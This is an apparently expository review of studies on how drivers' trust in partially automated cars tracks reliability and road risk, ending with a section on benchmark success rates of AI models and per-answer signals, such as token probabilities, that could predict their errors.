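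The experiment also showed that drivers' sense of danger can be a poor match for the real hazard. On the quiet highway, cruise control reduced the number of times the car followed another by less than 0.8 seconds from 81 to 11 an hour. Drivers could signal danger by squeezing a sensor with their thumb, but did so in only about 3 per cent of these close approaches. Half the drivers said they sometimes forgot to squeeze, so they may have felt danger more often than this. Still, a driver who doesn't feel that following closely is dangerous will not notice that the automation has made the drive safer in this respect.

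Toyota funded the study and employed one of its authors. The fixed order of the roads is a bigger problem than the funding, because it makes the effects of the road hard to separate from those of time spent driving.

### Trust before and after driving

Stapel and colleagues found no significant change in trust between questionnaires given before and after the drive. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, found large changes when they asked about specific situations. Their 106 participants worked for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, which funded the study. None had been in a Level 2 car before. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and also rode as a passenger. The cars were 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo.

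Before the drive, just after it and again two weeks later, participants saw 12 driving situations. For each they rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the system could handle it and that they would not need to take over. Six of the situations show the pattern:

| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal highway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 | Cope |
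| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 | Cope |
| Curve on the highway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 | Sometimes strayed out of lane on tight curves |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 | Could not merge by themselves |
| Deer crosses the highway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 | Could not detect animals |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 | Not established |

Danger alone cannot explain these changes, because trust rose for situations where a car ahead brakes hard and fell for the highway curve, which is less alarming. Before driving, participants trusted the cars slightly more on the curve than with hard braking. Afterwards, they trusted them much more with hard braking, which the cars could handle. During the drive, most participants had experienced a car straying on a tight curve.

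Across all 12 situations, the average score fell only from 3.29 to 3.10, but the standard deviation of the 12 scores rose from 0.55 to 0.78. Participants had begun to distinguish more sharply between situations. A measure of overall trust alone would have shown the slight fall but missed this sharper distinction. This may be one reason why Stapel and colleagues, who used questionnaires about trust in general, found no change.

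It is unclear how much of this came from driving. The sessions began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained the car's functions throughout. No comparison group heard the explanations without driving. Trust in the car's handling of deer fell although nobody encountered one, so participants probably learned about that limit from the expert or inferred it from the car's other weaknesses.

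Walker and colleagues relied on what was known about the cars' capabilities and did not count errors in each situation. That is good enough for the deer, which none of the cars could detect, but weak for night driving. They interpret the fall in trust in the cars at night as a better understanding of the cars' limits. But a fall in trust improves calibration only if trust was too high to begin with, and the study gives no figures for how the cars performed in the dark. Nobody drove at night, and participants may have become more cautious about anything that sounded difficult.

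Drivers can also learn to distinguish between functions of the same car. *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (2020) tested five cars and found that drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more than lane centring in all but one. Most of their uncomfortable moments came when lane centring struggled with common features of the road. The Corolla's drivers were likewise less comfortable with steering support than with cruise control. Their wariness was specific to a function that often needed their help, so difficult roads alone don't explain it.

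### When drivers hand over control

For safety, when drivers let the car drive matters more than what they say about trust. In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people drive a Tesla Model S around a 24-kilometre loop north of Berlin, with 13 kilometres of motorway and 11 of rural road. The drivers could use the automation whenever they wanted. Experimenters recorded what automation each driver used during six intervals of about two minutes, three on each kind of road, for a total of 114 observations per kind of road.

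| Function used | Motorway | Rural road |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | 87 (76%) | 72 (63%) |
| Speed control only | 21 (19%) | 27 (24%) |
| Neither | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |

Drivers handed over full control more often on the motorway, but they did so in most intervals on both roads. The counts are more dependable than the accompanying tests, because the McNemar statistics that Halama and colleagues report are larger than these counts allow. They report 86.81 for using neither function, where the maximum is 9, and 39.12 for using speed control only, where the maximum is 6.

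After each interval, drivers rated the system from 1 to 7. Trust was higher on the motorway (p = .010), though by the paper's figures road type accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Ratings of how useful and appropriate the automation was also differed by road, but ratings of how critical it seemed to use the system did not. This slightly favours the idea that drivers were judging what the automation could do over the idea that rural roads frightened them. The evidence is weak because criticality was low everywhere and the question was about the system's offer to take over rather than the road.

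Usefulness was also more closely related to handing over control (r = .43) than trust was (r = .25). People may let a car drive on motorways because they find them boring, and drive themselves on country roads because they enjoy it.

The availability of automated steering may also explain part of the difference. The Tesla's steering was available only when the system detected suitable conditions, and an icon showed when drivers could turn it on. Halama and colleagues compared use with the number of intervals, not with the number of times the steering became available. If it was available less often on the rural road, drivers would have used it less there even if they trusted it just as much.

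These results seem to conflict with those from the Corolla, where trust in the automation did not vary significantly with the road. Differences between the studies could explain this. The Tesla could steer by itself for long stretches, while the Corolla's steering needed constant help on every road. The researchers told the Corolla's drivers when to use the automation, but the Tesla's drivers decided for themselves. The Tesla's drivers also heard about its limits beforehand, and they scored 5.05 out of 6 on a scale of affinity for technology, so they may have paid attention. The two experiments would agree if drivers notice only large differences in what a car can do, but neither measured those differences.

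### After the first drive

People behave differently with an experimenter in the car. Halama and colleagues had two experimenters in the Tesla, who asked questions, gave directions and, when necessary, disciplined the driver. The researchers think this kept drivers more alert than they would have been alone. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* similarly found that workload in its experimental drives was higher under Level 2 automation than without it, and suggests that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road.

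*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025) found the opposite tendency in a four-week trial, in which 29 drivers used a car with Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, the odds that they were distracted or had both hands off the wheel were higher with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. These odds had risen since the first two weeks in two of the three groups, while the third had been highly distracted from the start. Drivers may have learned that the system worked well on the roads they used, or they may have become complacent after a few weeks without trouble. The greater caution seen in short experiments may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same drivers would behave a month later.

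Drivers' habits from easy roads matter most where the automation is only fairly reliable. *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (López, Moll and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an Audi and a Volkswagen on 159 kilometres of rural road near Valencia. One experienced driver drove both cars, and the researchers recorded where the automation switched itself off. It stayed on for over 90 per cent of the distance on roads that turned through less than 90 degrees per kilometre, but for less than 25 per cent on roads that turned through more than 360 degrees per kilometre. The automation needed a speed of at least 65 km/h, so it may sometimes have switched off on tight bends because the car had to slow down.

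López and colleagues consider the roads in between the most hazardous, because the automation stays on for 60 to 90 per cent of the distance, so a driver can come to rely on it and be surprised when it stops. The study did not test how ordinary drivers reacted, so this is a prediction about trust. If it is right, drivers need the best resolution on roads that look only moderately difficult.

Faded lane markings could show better than curves whether drivers watch the car according to its reliability or according to how dangerous the road looks. Wang and colleagues found that faded lines, and lines that hardly stand out from the pavement, were among the most common conditions in lane-keeping failures. On one pale road with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on the left. To a person steering by hand, such a road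 may look no more dangerous than any other. Drivers who responded to reliability would watch the car more closely there than on a gentle curve with fresh paint, while drivers who responded to apparent danger would watch it more closely on the curve. None of these experiments made that comparison, which would be hard to arrange safely on a public road.

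## Driving-simulator experiments

On real roads, conditions that make driving dangerous often make automation less reliable too. Fog, for example, can hide a stopped lorry from both the driver and the car's camera. In a simulator, experimenters can set danger and reliability separately. They can make the car drive perfectly through a snowstorm or leave its lane on a dry, empty motorway without injuring anyone. They also know exactly how often the car fails because they programmed the failures.

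The most useful design has four drives, one for each combination of a reliable or unreliable car and a safe or dangerous road. If trust depends only on reliability, it will differ between the cars but not between the roads, and the reverse if it depends only on situational risk. If both matter, the four drives also show whether they interact, for example because errors reduce trust more when the road is dangerous. Some simulator experiments don't vary reliability and risk independently, and their results are almost as hard to interpret as those from studies on real roads.

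### Users' trust and engineers' ratings

Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, studied a modified Renault Twizy intended to carry people and goods around a Dutch university campus. The car was not yet ready for road tests, so they could not count its errors and instead used the opinions of three engineers who were developing its software. The car was to have Level 4 automation, which is one step above conditional automation and should cope with anything inside the car's operational design domain.

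The engineers looked at bird's-eye drawings of nine urban scenarios and rated how reliably the finished car would handle each one, from 1 (not safely) to 5 (perfectly). The users were 62 students and employees of the University of Twente with no experience of automated cars. In a simulator, the car drove them towards each scenario at 50 km/h, and the experimenter paused the drive before the car dealt with it. The users then rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle the situation.

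| Scenario | Users' median trust | Engineers' median rating | Users' trust, judged against the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Crosswalk | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Too high |
| Uphill | 5 | 4 | Too high |
| Obstacle | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Curve | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Car | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
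| Roundabout | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

The users' medians average 3.78 and the engineers' 3.89, so overall trust was about right by the engineers' standard. The engineers rated the nine scenarios almost equally, so these ratings are not enough to judge users' resolution, their ability to tell where the car would do well. The correlation between the users' and engineers' medians is about −0.13, but eight of the nine engineers' medians are identical. The correlation therefore depends entirely on whether users trusted the car more or less at the junction, the one exception, than elsewhere. If the users' median there had been 3 instead of 4, the correlation would have been 0.35.

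The engineers also disagreed more than their medians show. Walker and colleagues write that the three generally agreed, but many of the individual ratings can be worked out from the published standard deviations. The ratings must have been 3, 4 and 5 for each of the crosswalk, the curve and the roadblock. For the roundabout they must have been 1, 4 and 5, so one engineer thought the car could not safely handle it. The users' median of 4 for the roundabout counts as a match, but it was far too high by that engineer's rating.

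When users explained their ratings, they often wrote about whether the sensors would detect something and how clearly it could be seen. One participant gave both the car's ability and the low risk as reasons for trust, writing that the sensors would easily detect some traffic cones and that the situation was not dangerous. Users trusted the car most on the uphill road, where 76 per cent of their answers described the situation as safe. The road looked empty up to the top of the hill, but the engineers were concerned about oncoming traffic on the other side that the car could not yet detect.

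General trust in automated vehicles also rose during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a scale of 1 to 7. Yet participants had only watched the car drive along streets without traffic and had never seen it deal with any of the nine scenarios. Its smooth driving on those streets was no evidence that it could handle a crosswalk.

### Rain, swerves and money

In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek had 40 people drive the same 33 kilometres of motorway under different conditions in a simulated car with conditional automation. Drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the car drove. They rated their trust aloud from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, and wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

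In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked well. In the high-risk drive, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The experimenters also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, although everyone received full pay.

| Average result | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
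| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

These are large differences, and trust and behaviour changed in the same direction. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk, but the experiment cannot show this, because the rain, the swerves and the money all changed together. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the threat to drivers' pay raised the cost of an error, the swerves were a sign that an error had become more likely, and the rain could do both. Drivers would have trusted the car less whether they cared only about danger or only about how well it steered.

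The extra takeovers are ambiguous for the same reason. Drivers took control two more times on average in a drive with four swerves, so they may have been correcting the steering rather than reacting to the weather.

A third drive had no added rain or financial threat, but the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust ratings were about a third lower after the failure than before it. Bad steering alone can therefore lower trust by about as much, in proportion, as rain, swerves and financial threat did together in the high-risk drive. But the swerves in the high-risk drive were much milder, so the comparison does not show how much of that drive's fall in trust came from steering. Measuring that would have required a drive with rain and perfect steering.

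All participants did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have weakened their result, since trust usually grows as people use a system. Their argument is reasonable, and the fixed order is a smaller problem than the mixture of causes.

### Changing the road and the car separately

Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships*, used the four-drive design with 37 drivers. They varied visibility (which they call external risk) and the reliability of the automated system (internal risk). Low reliability reduced trust in the automation, but low visibility had no significant effect on it.

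Drivers can therefore judge the car separately from the road, at least when they have seen its errors. This fits the on-road ratings Stapel and colleagues collected, in which trust in the automation did not vary significantly with road type.

Drivers with more trust in the automation generally watched the road less, but this link was weaker when visibility was poor. A trusting driver might therefore look at the road in fog, or before a curve, without having lost any trust in the car. Drivers with more trust also did better at a second task, and this benefit was larger when the system was reliable.

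*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives preliminary results from an experiment with the same design and four of the same researchers. This is probably the same experiment at an earlier stage, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The earlier paper describes in detail what the drivers faced.

The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a highway where stopped vehicles appeared ahead. It could brake in an emergency but could not steer around the stopped vehicles. A voice announced each one and said whether the driver needed to take control. Meanwhile, the driver searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os. Drivers gained a point for each Q they found and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop. Every warning was correct in the reliable condition, while 3 of the 10 in the unreliable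 condition were false alarms, all in the first half of the drive. Fog cut the distance drivers could see from about 300 metres to 150.

Average trust among the 27 people in the preliminary analysis was lower when the warnings were unreliable, but differed little with the fog. Petersen and colleagues report no statistical tests of these differences. Their questionnaire was less likely to show an effect of fog because it asked whether the automation did its job properly, behaved predictably and responded consistently. Someone frightened by the fog could still give the automation the highest ratings.

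Those full marks would have been correct, because the simulated fog did not make the warnings less accurate. Real fog can interfere with a car's sensors, so a driver with the same attitude on a real road might trust the car too much. The experiment shows that people can judge reliability separately from fog when the two are unrelated, but it does not test whether they know when fog makes a system less reliable.

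The second of two studies in *No Risk No Trust* (2019) did find an effect of the situation. Researchers varied how risky the driving situation was and what they told people about the car's reliability. People trusted the automation most, and rated it most reliable, when the situation was low-risk and they had been told the system was highly reliable. Two separate effects added together would produce this peak, so it is not evidence that risk and reliability interact.

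The results may differ because drivers had different information about the automation. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues varied how the system performed, so their drivers could judge it by its performance. People who have only a description of a car may judge it by how the road looks. But the experiments also used different kinds of danger. The first study in *No Risk No Trust* found that people judged risk by the type of traffic and by vehicles behaving abnormally. A car cutting in may alarm a driver more than fog, and it is also difficult for the automation to handle.

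Nearby traffic seems to strongly affect drivers' trust in automation. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022), drivers rated perceived risk and trust after other vehicles had merged or braked on a motorway. The movement of these vehicles relative to the driver's own car explained most of the variation in both ratings, which were highly correlated. Drivers trusted the automation more when they met the events a second time. When trust and perceived risk are this closely correlated, a researcher who asks only about trust may largely be measuring how threatening the traffic felt.

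People can distinguish a problem with the car from a problem with the road. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which internal faults, such as a sensor error, led to significantly lower trust than external obstacles, such as a roadblock.

Ayoub and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily weather can get mixed up with reliability. They had 42 students watch videos of an automated car that handled 95, 80 or 70 per cent of scenarios successfully. The students' stated trust quickly adjusted to these levels. However, the researchers put fog, snow or other bad weather in the failure videos and in only three of the others. They warned participants that failures could happen in good weather too. But if all six failures at the 70 per cent level happened in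 bad weather, as the description implies, then at least two in three bad-weather videos ended in failure and no good-weather video did. Participants could have predicted failures well from the weather alone.

The students also rated their trust after seeing whether the car had crashed, so a car with more crashes was almost bound to get lower ratings. Before each outcome, the researchers paused the video and asked whether the student would take control. Students whose session began with ten successes agreed with the car's later behaviour more often than those whose session began with ten failures. Early experience therefore still affected their decisions, even as their stated trust adjusted to the car's accuracy.

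A simpler approach is to keep the road the same and vary only the car's performance. Chen and Liu (2025) did this in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, with 60 drivers aged 20 to 30. Every drive took place in daylight on the same kind of three-lane road and included 15 events, of which the system classified 93, 80 or 60 per cent correctly. Its errors were either misses, where it failed to warn of an obstacle, or false alarms.

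Misses lowered trust more than false alarms did, especially when reliability was low. Drivers can therefore trust two systems with the same error rate differently, because they also consider the danger of each error, and a miss can lead to a crash while a false alarm is usually only a nuisance. At 80 and 60 per cent reliability, drivers who were also searching for letters on a tablet trusted the system less than those who were free to watch the road. The system and the road were the same for both groups, but an error could hurt the distracted drivers more.

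These experiments give stronger evidence that drivers' trust responds to reliability than that it responds to situational risk. Trust fell in every experiment in which people saw the system make many more errors. Dangerous surroundings lowered trust in only some experiments, but they often changed how closely people watched the road, whether or not trust changed. The experiments don't show that drivers can detect small differences in reliability, because most compared a nearly perfect system with one that failed every few minutes.

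### How trust recovers after a failure

In Ebinger and colleagues' third drive, 20 people experienced two strong swerves near the beginning, and the others near the end. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Among the people with early failures, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended and kept rising over later ratings until it fully recovered. They also watched the road more during the failure and returned to their videos soon afterwards.

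*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found the same pattern in two simulator experiments. Trust grew while the automation worked, dropped after a malfunction, and recovered as the drive continued without errors. In the first experiment, a request to take over also lowered trust temporarily, even though such a request means that the system has detected its limits and is working as designed. Drivers may therefore trust a car less because of the behaviour that makes it safe.

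Trust did not recover fully among Chen and Liu's drivers. The last three events in every drive were free of errors, and trust improved slightly after accurate warnings, but drivers with the less reliable systems still trusted them less than drivers with the highly reliable system trusted theirs. This need not contradict the other experiments, because a driver with the 60 per cent system had seen six errors within nine events, and three correct responses gave little reason to disregard them.

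Whether drivers should regain trust after failures depends on why the failures stopped. Ebinger and colleagues see the delay in regaining trust as a problem, because drivers lose some of the benefits of automation in the meantime. In their simulator, people who regained full trust were right to do so, because the script contained no more failures. On a real road, a driver whose car has twice entered the next lane within ten kilometres can't be sure the failures are over. Full trust a few minutes later would be justified only if the driver had some reason to think the cause had gone, such as the end of a stretch with faded lane markings.

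Lower trust did not make drivers safer in every respect. After a miss, drivers in Chen and Liu's experiment took about 0.41 seconds longer to respond in the next takeover. A car at 70 km/h travels 8 metres in that time. The drivers may have hesitated because they no longer believed the warnings. After a false alarm, they responded about 0.14 seconds faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

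Misses were most dangerous when the system was otherwise reliable. Drivers took 0.65 seconds longer to take control when the system missed an obstacle than when it warned them. When drivers had the 93 per cent reliable system and were doing a task on the tablet, the gap grew to 1.57 seconds, or about 30 metres of travel. The system made only one error in 15 events, so these drivers had good reason to trust it and to look away most of the time, but trusting it did not help them recognise the one event that needed their attention.

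### Telling drivers how reliable the car is

In the second experiment by Kraus et al., some drivers were told beforehand about the system's possible malfunctions, and their trust did not drop when one occurred. Kraus et al. had predicted this, reasoning that an expected failure does not contradict what people believe about the system. Stable trust is good calibration if the information had already brought trust to the right level, but it could be a bad sign if the information merely reassured drivers that malfunctions were nothing to worry about.

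Drivers cannot learn from general information of this kind when the next failure is likely, but they might from a display in the car. Walker and colleagues describe two experiments with such displays. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers seven bars that indicated the car's ability to continue driving itself, from 1 (none) to 7 (very high). Drivers with the display trusted the system less and spent less time looking at the road than drivers without it, yet they took control faster when they needed to.

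Kunze and colleagues (2019) gave drivers continuous feedback on how well the automation was performing. When visibility was low, these drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and got less done on their other task than drivers without the feedback. Walker and colleagues treat this as confirming Helldin's results. The display lowered trust in both studies, but Helldin's drivers looked at the road less and Kunze's looked at it more.

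The results can still be compatible. A driver who can rely on a display to show when the car is performing poorly may look away the rest of the time and look up when the bars fall. That would be better than paying moderate attention throughout, and it would be a clear example of resolution. The driver's attention to the road would then be lower when averaged over the whole drive but higher when measured only in fog.

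According to Walker and colleagues, the researchers assumed for both displays that the automation's reliability was known. This is easy in a simulator, where whoever programs the failures can also program the bars. A real car, however, has to estimate its reliability from the same sensors that may be failing. If the sensors miss an obstacle altogether, as in Chen and Liu's misses, the display may keep showing seven bars. Confidence signals from chat assistants have a similar weakness.

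The displays also changed in snow or fog, when drivers already had a visible reason to be careful. The comparison with drivers who saw the same weather without a display shows that the information had some effect of its own, but not whether drivers would believe a falling bar on a clear, empty road, where they have no other cue and would benefit most from the display.

The wording of information about reliability seems to matter less than the system's performance. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups whose simulated car gave correct suggestions 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. Each person made 16 short trips along a foggy street that ended at a junction. There, the system announced whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on, and the person had seven seconds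 to choose. Before each trip, a text described the system's reliability as either a chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure.

| Average result by share of correct suggestions | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Suggestions followed | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| Response time | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
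| Correct choices | 100% | 98% | 95% |

Average trust on the five-point scale was 3.47 with the positive wording and 3.56 with the negative wording, a difference that was not significant (p = .092). The type of error made a similarly small difference, with trust of 3.57 in false-alarm events and 3.46 in miss events. Li and colleagues call this effect significant, but the F statistic they print for it, 2.844, is too small to be significant and is the same as the one for wording, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

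The effect of reliability is much larger, although the analysis makes it look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues treat 480 trips as independent observations, but the trips came from 30 people, with only 10 at each level of reliability. Even if all the variation in trust were between people rather than between trips, people would still have trusted the perfect system significantly more than either of the others, but the difference between the 75 and 50 per cent systems might not be significant. The text also described each system accurately, so the experiment cannot separate what people learned by reading it from what they learned by watching.

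People followed almost exactly the same share of suggestions as were correct, and they could usually tell which ones were correct. With the 50 per cent system, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, whereas someone who knew only the average and followed half the suggestions at random would have chosen correctly half the time. We can calculate from these figures that people followed about 7 per cent of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 3 per cent of the right ones. They did so well because they could look at the junction and see whether anyone was there. When checking is this quick and effective, how well people's trust fits the system hardly matters.

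People with the perfect system checked it less. One said that in the last few trips she had practically stopped looking at the road and just followed the suggestions. The lower awareness ratings in her group suggest that others did something similar. This did no harm because the system was never wrong, but she would have had trouble noticing its first mistake.

The timing of information can also matter. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) gave 30 drivers a voice assistant that described the driving situation accurately either always or 67 per cent of the time. Drivers with the accurate assistant took control faster. They also obeyed more of its requests to take over, but only when the assistant first said what was happening and waited for the driver to ask for more. When it gave the full explanation at once, accuracy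 had no clear effect on how often drivers obeyed.

### What simulated danger leaves out

People in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them, so experimenters try to give them something else to lose. Ebinger and colleagues put half of the participants' pay at risk, while Petersen and colleagues' drivers lost as many points for a collision as they earned for 25 correct letters. Either penalty gives people a reason to be careful, but it reduces a crash to a small financial loss. A driver may decide that finding letters is worth an occasional collision, a trade-off they would not make on a real highway.

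Walker and colleagues acknowledge that feelings of vulnerability probably differ between a simulator and a road, and they did not measure how vulnerable their participants felt. They argue that the difference matters little for a slow vehicle on a campus. It could matter a great deal for a car at motorway speed. If simulated fog causes little fear, an experiment could find that fog has no effect on trust when real fog would have a strong one. Simulators therefore probably underestimate the effect of situational risk relative to that of reliability, because participants can see the car's errors as clearly as they would on a road but are not in physical danger.

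Simulators also make reliability unusually easy to learn. Chen and Liu's system faced an event about once a minute, so a driver could see six errors in an 18-minute drive. They also fixed the number of errors, so every driver with the 80 per cent reliable system saw exactly three in 15 events. If each event had carried an independent 20 per cent chance of error, about one of these drivers in six would have seen at most one error, the number that drivers with the 93 per cent reliable system saw. On a real road, where serious errors may be weeks or months apart, chance would mislead many more drivers about which of two cars is more reliable.

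## Tests of how assistants' errors vary by task

Researchers have to find an assistant's errors by giving it tasks and marking the answers, because nobody programs those errors in advance as experimenters do with a simulated car's. Some tests also measure how well a model predicts its own errors, which indicates whether an assistant could warn its users about them.

### Success rates of current models

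OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps without further instructions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 79 per cent of tasks without human help when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. If researchers assigned equal numbers of both, the average would be 52 per cent, which is far below the rate for monitoring and about twice the rate for writing that code.

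Task length predicted the agents' success less well than the type of work did. In October 2026, the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. A researcher who judged tasks only by how long they take a person would expect fairly similar results and miss the 54-point gap between monitoring and serving code.

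Tests of a single model show similar variation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run code. The table lists this result with the model's scores on other tests, which come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

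| What GPT-6 Astra had to do | Score |
|---|---|
| Solve research-level mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% |
| Solve theoretical physics problems (TheoPhysEval) | 98% |
| Work out puzzle games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Find assembly mistakes in photos of furniture | About 80% |
| Operate a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% |

Each test's makers chose its difficulty, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The two scores for the puzzle games come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and stores the model's notes. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle-game test. The same model can therefore be much less reliable in one company's product than in another's.

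Differences between models are just as large. On the physics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. A physicist who came to trust AI with such calculations by using Astra, and then switched to GLM, would get more wrong answers than right ones.

A model with a higher overall score can be worse at a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Later models have not removed the gap between benchmark scores and performance on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the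 two at the top of the group's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Assistants that solve research problems can fail at visual tasks that people find easy, which users might not expect. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models and three people 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the loops in a tangle. The people solved 96.1 per cent on average and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent and failed every puzzle in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5 per cent.

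These models are older than Astra, and models have become much better with images. The best score on the furniture test was 28 per cent in November 2025, and Astra scored 80 per cent ten months later. Current assistants may therefore do much better than 10.6 per cent on the puzzles. There were only five puzzles of each kind, so a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate as high as 52 per cent on that kind. But the overall gap between people and models was far too large to be chance.

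Tasks are often hard for models for different reasons than they are for people. A physicist needs years of study and has to look up formulas in papers. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 of the physics problems, and most other agents' scores also changed little. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

People follow a rope easily because they can keep looking back at it. A language model typically converts the image once into a fixed series of tokens, the small pieces of data it processes, and reasons from those. Zhang and colleagues designed the puzzles so that no short description in words would contain the answer. Spending almost 100 times as much on reasoning per puzzle raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent.

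Letting the models write and run image-processing code helped much more. With code, Fable 5 solved 50.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 37.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7 per cent. But the agents often failed to notice when their code went wrong. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent submitted the resulting route even though it had an image showing the line running through the hedge. An assistant's claim to have checked its work is weak evidence that the work is correct if the check needs the same ability as the task.

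Even within physics, skill at one part of the work may not extend to the rest. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents seem poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, but the team did not measure this.

### From a score to the next answer

An assistant can get the same score under two conditions but make different errors. Opus solved 46 physics problems with web search and 46 without it, but the problems it failed were not all the same. With search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on a problem that it solved without search. Without search, it made a small mistake in setting up an equation that it got right with search. The researchers ran each agent only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance, which can also affect the answers a user gets when asking the same question twice.

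Errors can also come in groups. GLM scored 21 with web search and 26 without, largely because one sign error near the start of a set of linked problems carried over into later answers. A person who noticed the first wrong answer should have trusted the next one much less, whatever GLM's average.

A high score also gives little information about how often rare errors occur. With 49 of 50 answers right, the true error rate on similar problems could be between almost zero and about 11 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key also matter when models make few errors. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. This kind of recheck can only raise a score, because nobody investigates an answer if the model and the expert made the same mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations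 when experts re-marked leading physics benchmarks.

### Signals that could predict an error

No average can show which answers are wrong, so a system that warns users needs a signal for each answer. There are four common candidates.

**Token probabilities.** At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the n tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

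probability of the answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives long answers low scores because they contain more tokens, so researchers often take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, to get an average per token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the average is 0.88.

These figures measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a model gives each of three phrasings of the right answer a probability of 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.1. Each right phrasing scores only 0.3, although together they have a probability of 0.9. Wrong answers can also score high, as "walk" did in the car wash experiment by Li and colleagues. When a model reasons before answering, its final answer may copy a number from the reasoning and so have a probability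 close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

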